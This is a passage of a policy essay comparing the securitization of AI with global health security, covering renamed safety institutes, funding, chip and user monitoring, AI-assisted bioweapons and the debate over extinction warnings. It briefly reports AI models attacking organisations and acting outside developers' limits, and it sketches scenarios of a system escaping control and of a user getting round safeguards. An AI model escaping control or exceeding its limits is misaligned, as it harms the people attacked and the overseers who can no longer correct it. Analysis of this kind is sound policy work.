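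Another difference is that Altman and Amodei sell the technology they were warning about, whereas the people who warned the Council about AIDS in 2000 did not make the virus. The warnings may still be sincere, but governments have a reason to ask what the companies would gain from the measures they propose. Altman himself raised a version of this problem when he said that anyone who believed they were the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else".

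The closest thing to a new reporting duty came from outside the Council. Before Trump met Xi Jinping on 24 September, the United States and China had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that they had agreed on a channel for these notifications. The channel covers two governments, while the International Health Regulations cover nearly all.

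### New names and a voluntary accord

After the 2023 statement, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes to test advanced models. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This is close to what securitization theory predicts, as a broad public concern narrowed to one that defence and interior ministries recognise.

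The American change in June 2025 is harder to fit into this pattern. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation. But the centre kept its work on cyber and biological risks and took on assessing foreign AI systems. Neither institute gained the power to make a company hand over a model.

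On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Putting an intelligence chief in charge is a sign that the government is treating AI as a security issue, but the appointment alone gives the Force no powers over the companies.

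The United States has restricted exports of advanced computer chips to China since October 2022, before any of these. This is the strongest measure that any government has taken over AI in the name of security. The United States acted because it feared a rival state, which is a different danger from the one in the 2023 statement. So far, governments have adopted binding measures to protect the nation but have mostly held meetings about the risks to humanity.

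### The 2025 study of American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the most systematic account of how Americans talk about AI and security. They chose 25 texts by government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*), and labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took most of the codes from securitization theory and added the rest after a first reading. They used software to count how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

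"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had only 383. Passages coded for regulation overlapped with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times, so writers who discussed rules mostly used the language of risk. "Militarization" overlapped with "adversary" 18 times, while "regulation" did so once. Reading the passages, they found that the texts differed both in what they said was in danger and in how they argued:

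| Text | What is in danger | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, report (2019) | The United States, from China | Threat |
| President Biden's executive order on AI (2023) | National security | Risk |
| Center for AI Safety, statement (2023) | Humanity | Threat |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, three statements (2023–24) | Humanity | Risk |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* (2024) | The "free world", led by the United States | Threat |
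| State Department, statement on AI and development (2024) | Nothing | Normal politics |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells base much of their argument on the contrast between the first two texts. "Regulation" accounts for 20 per cent of the codes in Biden's order and 3 per cent in the commission's report, while "militarization" accounts for under 2 per cent in the order and about 11 per cent in the report. They attribute this mainly to the institutions, since a security commission looks for enemies and a White House managing many departments looks for rules. They also suggest that Trump's first administration leaned towards threats and Biden's towards risks, but call the evidence inconclusive.

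The percentages make the comparison look stronger than it is. An executive order gives agencies instructions, so it will contain more about regulation than a report on military competition, whoever is president. The study is also small. Its texts are all American and selected by hand, and the latest date from 2024, before the renamings and the accord. It does not report that a second person coded the same passages to check for agreement. The texts also show only what speakers said, not whether any audience accepted it.

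Some of the labels are also debatable. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say the 2023 statement presents AI as a threat because it concerns extinction and puts AI beside nuclear war, which has justified exceptional measures. But the signatories used the word "risk" and did not ask for emergency powers. They also put AI beside pandemics, which, between emergencies, governments have managed mostly through routine programmes.

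The study's most useful distinction is between measures that need a security claim and those that do not. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see this as normal politics, because drug makers and airlines face similar duties. A system in which governments registered, monitored and controlled every powerful model would probably need securitization first. Biden's reporting requirement is less clearly normal politics than they suggest, because it relied on the Defense Production Act, the emergency law officials had also used for COVID-19 vaccines. Congress had passed no ordinary statute that could support the requirement. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

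Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use historical examples about biological weapons and a scheme from climate policy research for distinguishing threats from risks, but no evidence from health.

### Borrowing the tools of pandemic preparedness

Those who do look to health as a precedent for AI mostly want to borrow its arrangements for emergencies. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil argued that under Biden's order agencies would test models for dangerous abilities, but that nobody had planned what the government should do if a model had them. He proposed copying features of the White House pandemic office that Congress created in 2022. That office has to consider every kind of biological threat, including any that no other agency covers, decide which agency does what, run drills, and advise the president directly.

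Wasil imagines a whistleblower who reveals a technique that makes a publicly available model design a new biological weapon. Officials would have little time to act before the technique spread, and they would respond better if they had rehearsed. Wasil acknowledges that AI differs from pandemics. Scientists understand pathogens much better than they understand AI models, dangerous biological research takes place in regulated laboratories, and the dangers from AI are more varied than those from disease.

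As evidence from health, he describes the office's legal duties. He could not say whether the office worked, because it was new and had not faced a pandemic. A later president could neglect an AI office modeled on it as easily as the second Trump administration has neglected this one.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea into ten recommendations. The government would regularly interview staff at AI companies, place auditors inside the companies, run a hotline, write response plans with agreed triggers, and hold drills. Pandemic preparedness is one of several models for the recommendations, along with counter-terrorism and cybersecurity. The proposal for auditors is based on nuclear power, where inspectors work permanently at the plants.

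Three invented cases test the government's readiness: a system that escapes its developer's control, a foreign theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a user who gets round a model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. In the first, employees at an AI company are worried about a system that is speeding up its own development, but do not know whom to tell or whether anyone would listen. A hotline would alert the authorities when the organisation responsible stays silent, much as reports from doctors and journalists alert the WHO.

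The proposal closest to the International Health Regulations is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Yi Zeng, who was invited to speak at the Council's 2023 meeting, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the project. They considered five existing systems, for nuclear safety, climate science, trade, health, and air and sea transport. They took information-sharing, early warning and rapid response from the health system. They want countries and companies to disclose what advanced models can do and share reports of safety incidents, and they want regular joint tests.

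Their account of the health model is too generous. They credit the WHO with preventing global outbreaks through reporting, source tracing and "emergency quarantine and resource allocation mechanisms", but the WHO cannot order governments to quarantine anyone or share resources. The project's leaders say that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions because AI is unusually complex, but they do not mention that the WHO has often failed to work as designed.

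People who design AI governance draw little on health. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. She concluded from other surveys that nuclear models appear dominant, especially in proposals about catastrophic risk. Her own review cannot show that they are, because she looked only for nuclear comparisons. Well-known proposals include an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency and a state programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

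Hatz also answers the complaint that AI is too unlike nuclear weapons for the comparison to help. Most of the writers she reviewed used the nuclear record to describe strategic problems precisely, to find out what would not work, and to get ambitious ideas taken seriously, rather than to transfer a policy unchanged. The health comparison can be useful in the same ways, but the writers above use it almost entirely as a source of things to copy and pay little attention to what went wrong.

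### Warnings against the security frame

Other writers think the security frame is itself the danger. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025), Leicht criticised a strategy published by Hendrycks and two co-authors, in which great powers would deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Leicht objected that the strategy assumed national security agencies would take over AI. He pointed out that American defence contracts for AI were small and that private investors were paying for progress. Trump had also presented a $500 billion data-centre project almost entirely as a civilian achievement.

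Leicht thinks that predictions of a takeover could help bring one about, because several groups gain from making them. An AI company with close government ties is harder for new firms to displace. Defence contractors get contracts, and safety advocates get a hearing from Republicans who would never regulate a commercial product. When everybody else starts talking about security to keep up, the prediction comes true even though no one argued that it should. He joked about the rush to rename safety institutes.

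He gives five reasons for caution. Secrecy would shut out experts and voters, and the change would be hard to reverse. Other countries might be more inclined to fight if they were denied access to the technology. Government control could damage a successful industry, and a military race would leave less time for safety.

Leicht does not discuss disease, but his account of who gains from securitization resembles what health researchers found when they spoke with generals. He bases his claim that securitization is irreversible on a general view of how bureaucracies and contractors behave. Most COVID-19 powers ended, which is evidence against so strong a claim. His description of American policy is also out of date, now that an intelligence chief heads a presidential force on AI. But the 2026 accord left control with the companies, which is closer to the commercial path he preferred than to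 a government takeover.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who died in March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, gave a different warning. His doctoral dissertation was about "macrosecuritization failure", the repeated failure of states to take extraordinary action for the survival of humanity. The memorial post *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023* reproduces its abstract. He studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the talks that led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014.

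Sears argued that because no world government can act for humanity, the success of a claim that a technology threatens everyone depends on the great powers. Each power hears the technology described both as a danger to everyone and as a danger to whichever country falls behind. The second view tends to prevail when the balance of power is unstable, when domestic groups that favour it have influence over the state, and when leaders fear their rivals more than the technology. Governments then race to build it despite the warnings.

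Trump's 2026 speech to the General Assembly closely fits Sears's theory. He boasted of leading China "by a lot" and said the United States would keep it that way. The Security Council's response to COVID-19 also fits, though none of Sears's three cases is an epidemic. The Council spent 100 days on its resolution while Washington and Beijing argued about blame. Aschenbrenner's essay, in which he warns that the United States must win, is the kind of story Sears thought dangerous.

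Sears was willing to use security language, but wanted a policy of "existential security" that would protect humankind. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) doubt that this avoids the problem. They argue that somebody has to speak for humanity, and that the people most likely to do so are already powerful. They fear that "a global security elite" would present its own interests as everyone's, and note that states have often justified violence in the name of humanity or civilisation.

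They also criticise Sears for treating risks as threats. Because risks never end, emergency measures against them might not end either. As an example of where this leads, they cite an article on dangerous technologies in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered worldwide surveillance to stop anyone from building them.

Hobson and Corry ask "security for whom?" about AI and other existential risks. Simon Rushton asked the same question about global health 12 years earlier, but they do not use the history of global health. Rushton could test the question against particular outbreaks and budgets, whereas their argument is still mostly about what might happen.

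Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells disagree that national and global security must conflict. They argue that if the United States makes its companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, terrorists will also find the weights harder to steal. They add that states gave up their biological weapons programmes out of national interest and only then negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. On this view, the effect on other countries depends on which danger a government fears, since measures against misuse or loss of control tend to protect them as well, while measures to stay ahead of a rival do not.

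### Biological weapons made with AI

AI security and health security overlap in the risk that someone will use an AI system to cause an epidemic. That person would have to choose or design a pathogen, obtain the genetic material, grow the pathogen and release it. A model could supply knowledge for each step and explain why an experiment had failed, but it could not provide hands-on skill or a laboratory.

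There are three main chances to stop such a person. The AI company can build the model to refuse, and firms that make DNA to order can check what customers ask for. If both fail, doctors and laboratories have to notice the outbreak and contain it. AI companies and their regulators are responsible for the first, and the last is the ordinary work of global health security. Under the International Health Regulations, officials must report a dangerous outbreak whether or not someone caused it deliberately.

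In 2023 Amodei told American senators that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks within two or three years. How soon this could happen remains disputed. A commentary in Think Global Health argues that advanced models can already design pathogens and improve laboratory procedures faster than trained virologists, but its two examples only weakly support that claim. In the first, experts built horsepox virus from mail-order DNA in 2017 without needing AI. In the second, an AI model proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in 2022, but these were chemicals, which are not infectious, and nobody made them.

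Governments can act before settling this question because the safeguards are fairly cheap and also help against people who do not use AI. Checking DNA orders, for example, would have been sensible even without AI. Amodei asked the Council for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. By itself, this would add little because the 1972 convention already prohibits developing them by any method. The convention has no inspectors, so his requests for verification and incident reporting matter more.

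The commentary is more convincing when it argues that security agencies and technology regulators are writing the rules, while the WHO gives technical advice and has no say in decisions. It describes American policy in 2025 as a retreat from international cooperation into national biodefence, and cites a proposed "Biothreat Radar" that would detect new pathogens within 24 hours. But by the commentary's own figures, the same budget proposal would have cut the agency that develops emergency vaccines and drugs by $360.6 million, and the national stockpile by $215 million. Calling biological attack a security threat did not stop the government from proposing cuts even to programmes meant to defend Americans against it.

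Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also use this case to show how one country's fear can protect others. A government that makes its AI companies restrict what models reveal about pathogens makes everyone a little safer, even if it cares only about its own citizens. Spending on domestic detection helps other countries much less. If somebody released an engineered virus in Kampala, the Ugandan health workers and laboratories that found Ebola there in May 2026 would be the most likely to find it, and Uganda was losing almost half of its health aid that year.

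## Which lessons from health carry over to AI

Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, so by the end of 2026 there was less than two years of evidence on the effects of giving government AI work a security label, compared with a quarter of a century of evidence in health. The table compares the main effects found in health with the AI evidence, and the last column gives a judgement of how strong that evidence is.

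| Effect | What happened in health | AI evidence, 2025–26 | Strength of the AI evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security claim brings in money | AIDS funding rose steeply, for several reasons at once | The institutes' budgets stayed flat after the renaming; Britain's rose after real incidents | Fair, but from two countries |
| The fears of powerful states come first | Rich countries got vaccines first and set the priorities | Britain's institute dropped bias and free speech; the American one assesses Chinese models | Good on which harms count, thin on poorer states |
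| Monitoring spreads to other uses | Police obtained contact-tracing data that officials could read | Mostly proposals, and one lawsuit over chatbot records | Weak |
| Present problems lose out | Endemic disease lost its share of aid more often than it lost money | Headlines about extinction did not make people worry less about present harms | Good on public opinion, weak on institutions |
| Claims outrun the evidence | Writers repeated inflated HIV rates for African armies for years | Nobody can yet check the gravest forecasts, but lesser incidents have happened | Too early to judge |

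### Money before and after the security label

The security label alone brought Britain's AI institute no extra money. The previous government founded the institute in November 2023 and promised to keep its yearly funding level for the rest of the decade if the need continued. It became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the Treasury gave it £240 million that June, out of £2 billion for a plan to spread the use of AI. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), says this comes to £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, slightly less than the £66 million of 2025/26, and is meant "to maintain current operations".

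The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did no better, receiving $10 million in fiscal 2026, the first full budget year after its renaming, and the same in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Level funding may have been a good result that year. Congress rejected cuts the White House had proposed to the standards agency that houses the centre, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

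Both governments became more willing to pay in 2026, after AI systems broke into the computers of real organisations. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". Jay Obernolte, a Republican whose bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, thought it needed closer to $100 million and said the attack made this urgent. He had already withdrawn an amendment for the larger sum because nobody could yet say what CAISI would need, so the American increase was still a proposal.

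On 24 October the British government announced another £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a laboratory that would use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which linked the package to the summer's incidents. The announcement did not include a yearly figure for AISI. If the government spreads the £120 million evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, the institute's budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year.

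Britain's increase came 20 months after the renaming and about three months after OpenAI's disclosure. The US Congress had also waited for a case at home before approving the large sum for Ebola in 2014. The security label may still have helped, because ministers already had an institute with the right name and contacts when they wanted to act. Lobbying also played a part. The industry body techUK had asked for more AISI funding before the budget and called the increase a "welcome win" in its *Budget Bytes*.

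Britain spends much more on this work than the United States. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. AISI's official budget is roughly eight times CAISI's at recent exchange rates, so Transformer may be counting money that CAISI gets from elsewhere.

The largest American sums are for building AI. In its defence request for fiscal 2027, the Trump administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is 4,600 times CAISI's yearly budget, though the comparison is a little unfair because data centres cost far more than a team of testers. Congress had also not approved the request by November, and House appropriators called the administration's plan to fund defence through a separate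 fast-track bill "risky and uncoordinated". But the request alone weakens Leicht's March 2025 argument that small defence contracts were a sign the security agencies were not taking over AI.

Security language may therefore raise more money for AI without that money going to the recipients AI safety advocates expect. Health had a milder version of this problem. AIDS money paid mostly for treatment, even though some officials had argued for it by citing the disease's threat to armies.

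### Which harms count, and for whom

Britain's renamed institute no longer works on bias or freedom of speech, and a £5 million research fund reflects its priorities. The grants, of up to £200,000 each, support work on problems such as preventing the misuse of AI and protecting critical systems from failure, according to the UK government.

The 2026 budget extended the same list. By techUK's count, AI security received more than £415 million, including £165 million for biosecurity, £130 million for two cyber-defence projects and the extra money for AISI. The chancellor also announced £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The British government's idea of security is therefore wider than defence against rival states, since an agent that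 escapes control is not a foreign enemy.

One everyday harm did get money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs, and techUK lists £23 million for an AI Economics Institute. Neither mentions money to address discrimination by automated systems. British equality law still applies to such systems, and other regulators can enforce it, but discrimination is no longer part of the remit of the institute that has the technical staff and access to unreleased models.

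The American list is narrower and more concerned with rivals. Congress directed CAISI's parent agency to evaluate Chinese as well as American AI. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has the task of ensuring that the United States "continues to lead the World", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton, the intelligence chief, leads it with three others, including a Pentagon technology official and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. Trump said that the force would also deal with consumer and religious groups. How much weight it gives their concerns will be unclear until its first report.

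Poorer states had little influence on the early rules for AI. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire et al., 2024) cites a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, more than a third of which came from the United States and Britain and none from African or South American countries. The review is old, and it could have missed documents because standard databases do not index such guidance.

Poorer states now have more of a voice, though mainly outside the security bodies. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue open to every member, and in February 2026 India became the first developing country to host the international AI summit. These talks do not always address rich countries' security concerns. At the previous summit, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the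 United States refused. Britain said the text did too little to address national security, and three days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Poorer countries gain more from having something to bargain with than from a seat at a meeting. Indonesia could withhold bird flu samples that rich countries needed for their vaccines. Few poorer countries control anything that an AI company needs as urgently. Some have the copper and other minerals that go into data centres, so the American link between HIV money and Zambian minerals matters for AI too. Their people's data is less useful to developers because there is less of it. Jecker and colleagues quote a 2018 estimate that an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while an average household in Mozambique generated none. Mozambique has probably changed since then, but a gap that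 large is unlikely to have closed.

Few actors control AI, and security policy is tightening that control. By July 2026, according to Transformer, the American government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and had delayed an OpenAI model before approving it. A hospital in Nairobi that relied on such a model could lose access because of a decision in Washington. Leicht had warned that security policy would make access less equal. Hatz reports the same worry about proposals for a "club" of advanced states that would share AI's benefits with members and restrict supplies to others. Critics have long made this complaint about the nuclear system, and people who watched rich countries reserve COVID-19 vaccines have good reason to make it about AI.

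### Monitoring chips and users

Most proposals to monitor AI begin with computing power. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can design or make them, so governments may be able to track them. Hatz describes proposals that treat chips much as arms inspectors treat the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. One, "Chips for Peace", would have member states regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together limit what non-members can buy.

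Other plans concern the companies that rent out computing power and the people who use the finished models. They differ greatly in how much they would reveal about individuals:

| What someone monitors | Example | What the monitor learns | Possible other use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips | A bill of May 2025 in the US Congress to make advanced chips verify their location | Roughly where a chip is | Pressure on foreign buyers |
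| Training of very large models | President Biden's reporting rule, which Trump revoked in January 2025 | Who is training a model, and its test results | Commercial or military intelligence |
| Foreign customers of cloud companies | A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 | Names, payments and large training projects | Tracking foreign firms and researchers |
| Users of AI models | Companies' own scanning for misuse | What people write | Police investigations and lawsuits |

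The health precedent gives little reason to fear location checks on chips, because checking a chip in a data centre reveals almost nothing about any person. Such checks might also work better than present controls, which smugglers can evade. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a push for stricter export controls began in Congress that month, amid allegations that a Singapore-based data centre company had helped to supply restricted chips to China.

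The objection to location checks is about trust between states. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, over suspicions that a chip designed for the Chinese market contained tracking or remote shut-off features. Nvidia denied it and argued publicly against building such features into any chip, because hackers could exploit them. Nvidia has an interest in selling chips, but buyers' distrust is a real problem, as Indonesia's distrust of American motives was in the dispute over H5N1.

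Monitoring AI users raises the same privacy problem as contact tracing. A person may tell a chatbot about an illness, a crime or a political plan, and the company can usually read it. The case for monitoring is still strong. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had caught a group it linked to the Chinese state using its model to attack about 30 organisations. It could not have caught the group without looking at how customers used the system. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its reviewers might pass a conversation to the police if it showed an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else.

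Records kept for these purposes can also be used for others. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a federal magistrate ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a higher judge upheld the order. The users had no part in the dispute. This is a mild case of surveillance creep, since a court supervised the transfer. It is also only one case, and there is no AI equivalent yet of the investigations in which journalists uncovered police use of check-in data.

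Four safeguards follow from the contact-tracing record:

- The monitor should collect as little as possible, and systems should keep personal data in a form that officials cannot read.
- A law, and not a minister's promise, should forbid other uses from the start.
- The powers should expire unless a legislature votes to renew them.
- A body that the government does not control should check compliance.

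Encryption can help with the first of these for chips, but it is harder to use for conversations, because a company cannot check messages for attempts to make a weapon if nobody can read them. The other three therefore matter more for users.

The United States is poorly placed to meet the last one. CAISI has the expertise to check companies and the government's own programmes, but Transformer reports that in 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days, the Commerce Department took down a web page on its testing agreements with three companies, and the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. No one in government or the companies is legally required to listen to it. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence when the administration blocked Mythos and Fable, and a small group of presidential advisers and business leaders made the decision.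 This supports Leicht's prediction that security policy would shut out experts, though here politics inside the White House seems to have done more to exclude them than military secrecy did.

### Whether talk of catastrophe hides present harms

Some critics think extinction warnings draw attention away from present AI harms, as fear of outbreaks drew it away from malaria. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI was already doing damage. *Big bang, low bar* discusses this complaint.

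Jecker and colleagues argue that people give too much weight to the story of human extinction because it is dramatic, and so overlook five present harms: biased decisions, invented facts, the replacement of creative work, misinformation and the loss of privacy. They add that the people telling this story often run AI companies, which gives them a conflict of interest, or belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and many of whose members give great weight to future generations. They want ethicists to consider extinction risk together with present harms and AI's possible benefits, not to ignore it.

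Jecker and colleagues link the argument to endemic disease by quoting the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who mocked the logic of effective altruism as a reason to spend money on computers instead of malaria nets. William MacAskill, one of the movement's leading philosophers, has conceded that his view would direct some resources away from the world's poor. But Jecker and colleagues do not show that any donor cut spending on nets to pay for AI research. Their article is a work of philosophy and does not test their claim about attention either.

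In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments, which they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in all. They published their hypotheses in advance. They assigned participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how large their impact would be.

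| Study | Participants | Effect of the catastrophe headlines on the rating of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 on a 5-point scale |
| 2, May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in Britain | Impact down 0.42 and likelihood up 0.36 on 10-point scales |
| 3, June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | No clear change on any measure |

The headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the third study, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophic ones, and more likely to do so.

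Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study fits the critics' view, and it just misses the usual standard for significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi call the evidence mixed. The third study, which was larger and asked each participant about every outcome instead of one, found a small, insignificant rise. Together, the experiments are good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people forget about bias or job losses.

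Hoes and Gilardi's experiments cannot show the effect of years of headlines like those they tested, and the participants were members of a paid survey panel. A more serious limitation is that the worry was often about institutions. *Nature*'s editors feared that technology executives would dominate the discussion, and endemic disease lost out in aid agencies' budgets regardless of what the public thought. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi and leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts their result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

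Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, criticize the institutional version step by step. As they describe it, critics claim that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, keeps public discussion on the future and leads politicians to legislate for it. They agree that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains this better. The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement included many academics and others with nothing to sell. Even if such talk did raise investment, some of the money could go to present problems.

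Their reply also lacks measurements. They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused these effects, but nobody has looked hard for it. One of them also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the danger of advanced AI. A better test would track what regulators, newspapers and research funders did before and after 2023, as Shiffman tracked aid budgets.

Britain is the closest thing to such a test so far. The institute stopped working on bias entirely, rather than giving it a smaller share of a growing budget. But the extinction warnings that critics blame were probably not the cause. The institute had studied bias alongside the risk of losing control of AI from the start, and dropped it when ministers turned to crime and national security. Alarm about those threats may have been the cause instead.

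### Where AI is unlike a disease

Governments share an interest in stopping a virus, but several want to have the most powerful AI. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). AI also brings benefits that no epidemic does. Jecker and colleagues mention two new antibiotics that researchers found with its help. A government that slowed AI might delay the next one.

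The most hopeful lesson from health, that a shared alarm can lead to binding rules, applies less well to AI. After SARS, governments finished new reporting rules in two years because each of them gained from hearing about outbreaks elsewhere. A government that reports a dangerous ability in its own AI, however, may tell a rival what is possible. The lesson of the Security Council's 100 days of argument over COVID-19 applies more strongly, because rivalry obstructed cooperation then even though nobody wanted the virus to spread. The American government has not ignored reporting, but it gave the job to Clayton's force, whose main purpose is to stay ahead. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and must consider how companies and agencies report incidents.

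Some of the nuclear history that Hatz reviews fits AI better here than anything in health. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom she cites, argue that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that the great powers will agree on AI before they share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like. Another study in her review modelled a race between developers and found that spending on safety could increase the danger by encouraging them to release immature systems sooner. Health has no obvious equivalent, since protecting laboratory workers better does not start a race to spread disease.

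Private companies control AI, whereas the government of the country where a new disease appears controls the first samples. This weakens the comparison with the International Health Regulations, which work through governments. A health ministry can order its hospitals to report Ebola, but CAISI cannot order a company to report anything. Kratsios told Congress that the center struggles to recruit testers who could earn much more from the companies. Elbe's fear of a military takeover is also less pressing for now, because private investors are paying for most of the progress in AI.

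AI companies resemble vaccine makers more than they resemble viruses. Governments funded the vaccine makers, took on their risks and then struggled to decide who would get the doses. The lesson from those contracts, and from the argument over the pathogen annex, is that a government has most influence before a company has the product. With AI, that moment has partly passed. Governments can still set conditions when they buy AI services, approve data centres or supply computing power, and AISI says it has privileged access to the companies' models and methods. But techUK reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are giving Britain's biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits and access to models. Poor countries learned from PEPFAR how hard it is to refuse a funder's terms when they depend on the service it pays for, and a regulator that relies on AI companies could end up in a similar position.

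AIDS had already killed millions of people when Gore spoke to the Security Council in January 2000, whereas the gravest AI harms, such as extinction or an engineered epidemic, are forecasts. The lesson about exaggerated claims therefore applies more strongly to AI. Researchers could eventually correct the figures for HIV in African armies by testing soldiers, but nobody can test a forecast of extinction in the same way, so a wrong forecast could go uncorrected for much longer. A correct one could also be ignored for lack of proof.

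The incidents of 2026 narrow this gap but do not close it. AI systems attacked Hugging Face and an Australian government health statistics website. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. These events are evidence that AI systems can find and exploit weaknesses and have acted outside the limits their developers set. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, just as an outbreak of 20 cases is weak evidence about a pandemic that kills millions.

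Because so few people have visibly suffered from AI, money for AI safety may also be easier to cut than money for AIDS was. Identifiable patients depended on HIV treatment, whereas a tester who finds a dangerous fault before a model's release protects people who will never know about it. AI safety looks more like pandemic preparedness, which governments funded generously after each disaster before losing interest. Britain increased its AI safety funding within months of the first serious incidents, so it is too early to know whether the money will last through a quiet year.

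AI also has no close match for endemic disease. Bias is the usual candidate because it is constant, mostly harms people with little power and is rarely major news, but it is harder to measure. Health researchers who looked for crowding out had death counts for each disease, separate budgets and treatments of known cost. Nobody counts the people rejected by biased hiring software, and the money for dealing with it is spread among labour inspectors, equality bodies and courts. Researchers would have trouble detecting even a large diversion of resources, which weakens both confident claims that AI security is crowding out work on present harms and confident denials.

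The same companies and often the same models cause both present and future harms, whereas malaria and Ebola are different infections. An audit that requires a company to explain how it tests its systems could reveal both biased answers and dangerous abilities. Lal and colleagues' case for joining health security to ordinary care is therefore stronger in AI, because staff and laboratories are easier to share when the object of study is the same. Work on present harms and work on future harms would still compete for specialists. AISI has a little over 100 technical staff, and any who are testing whether an agent will escape its controls are unavailable to test whether a hiring system rejects women.
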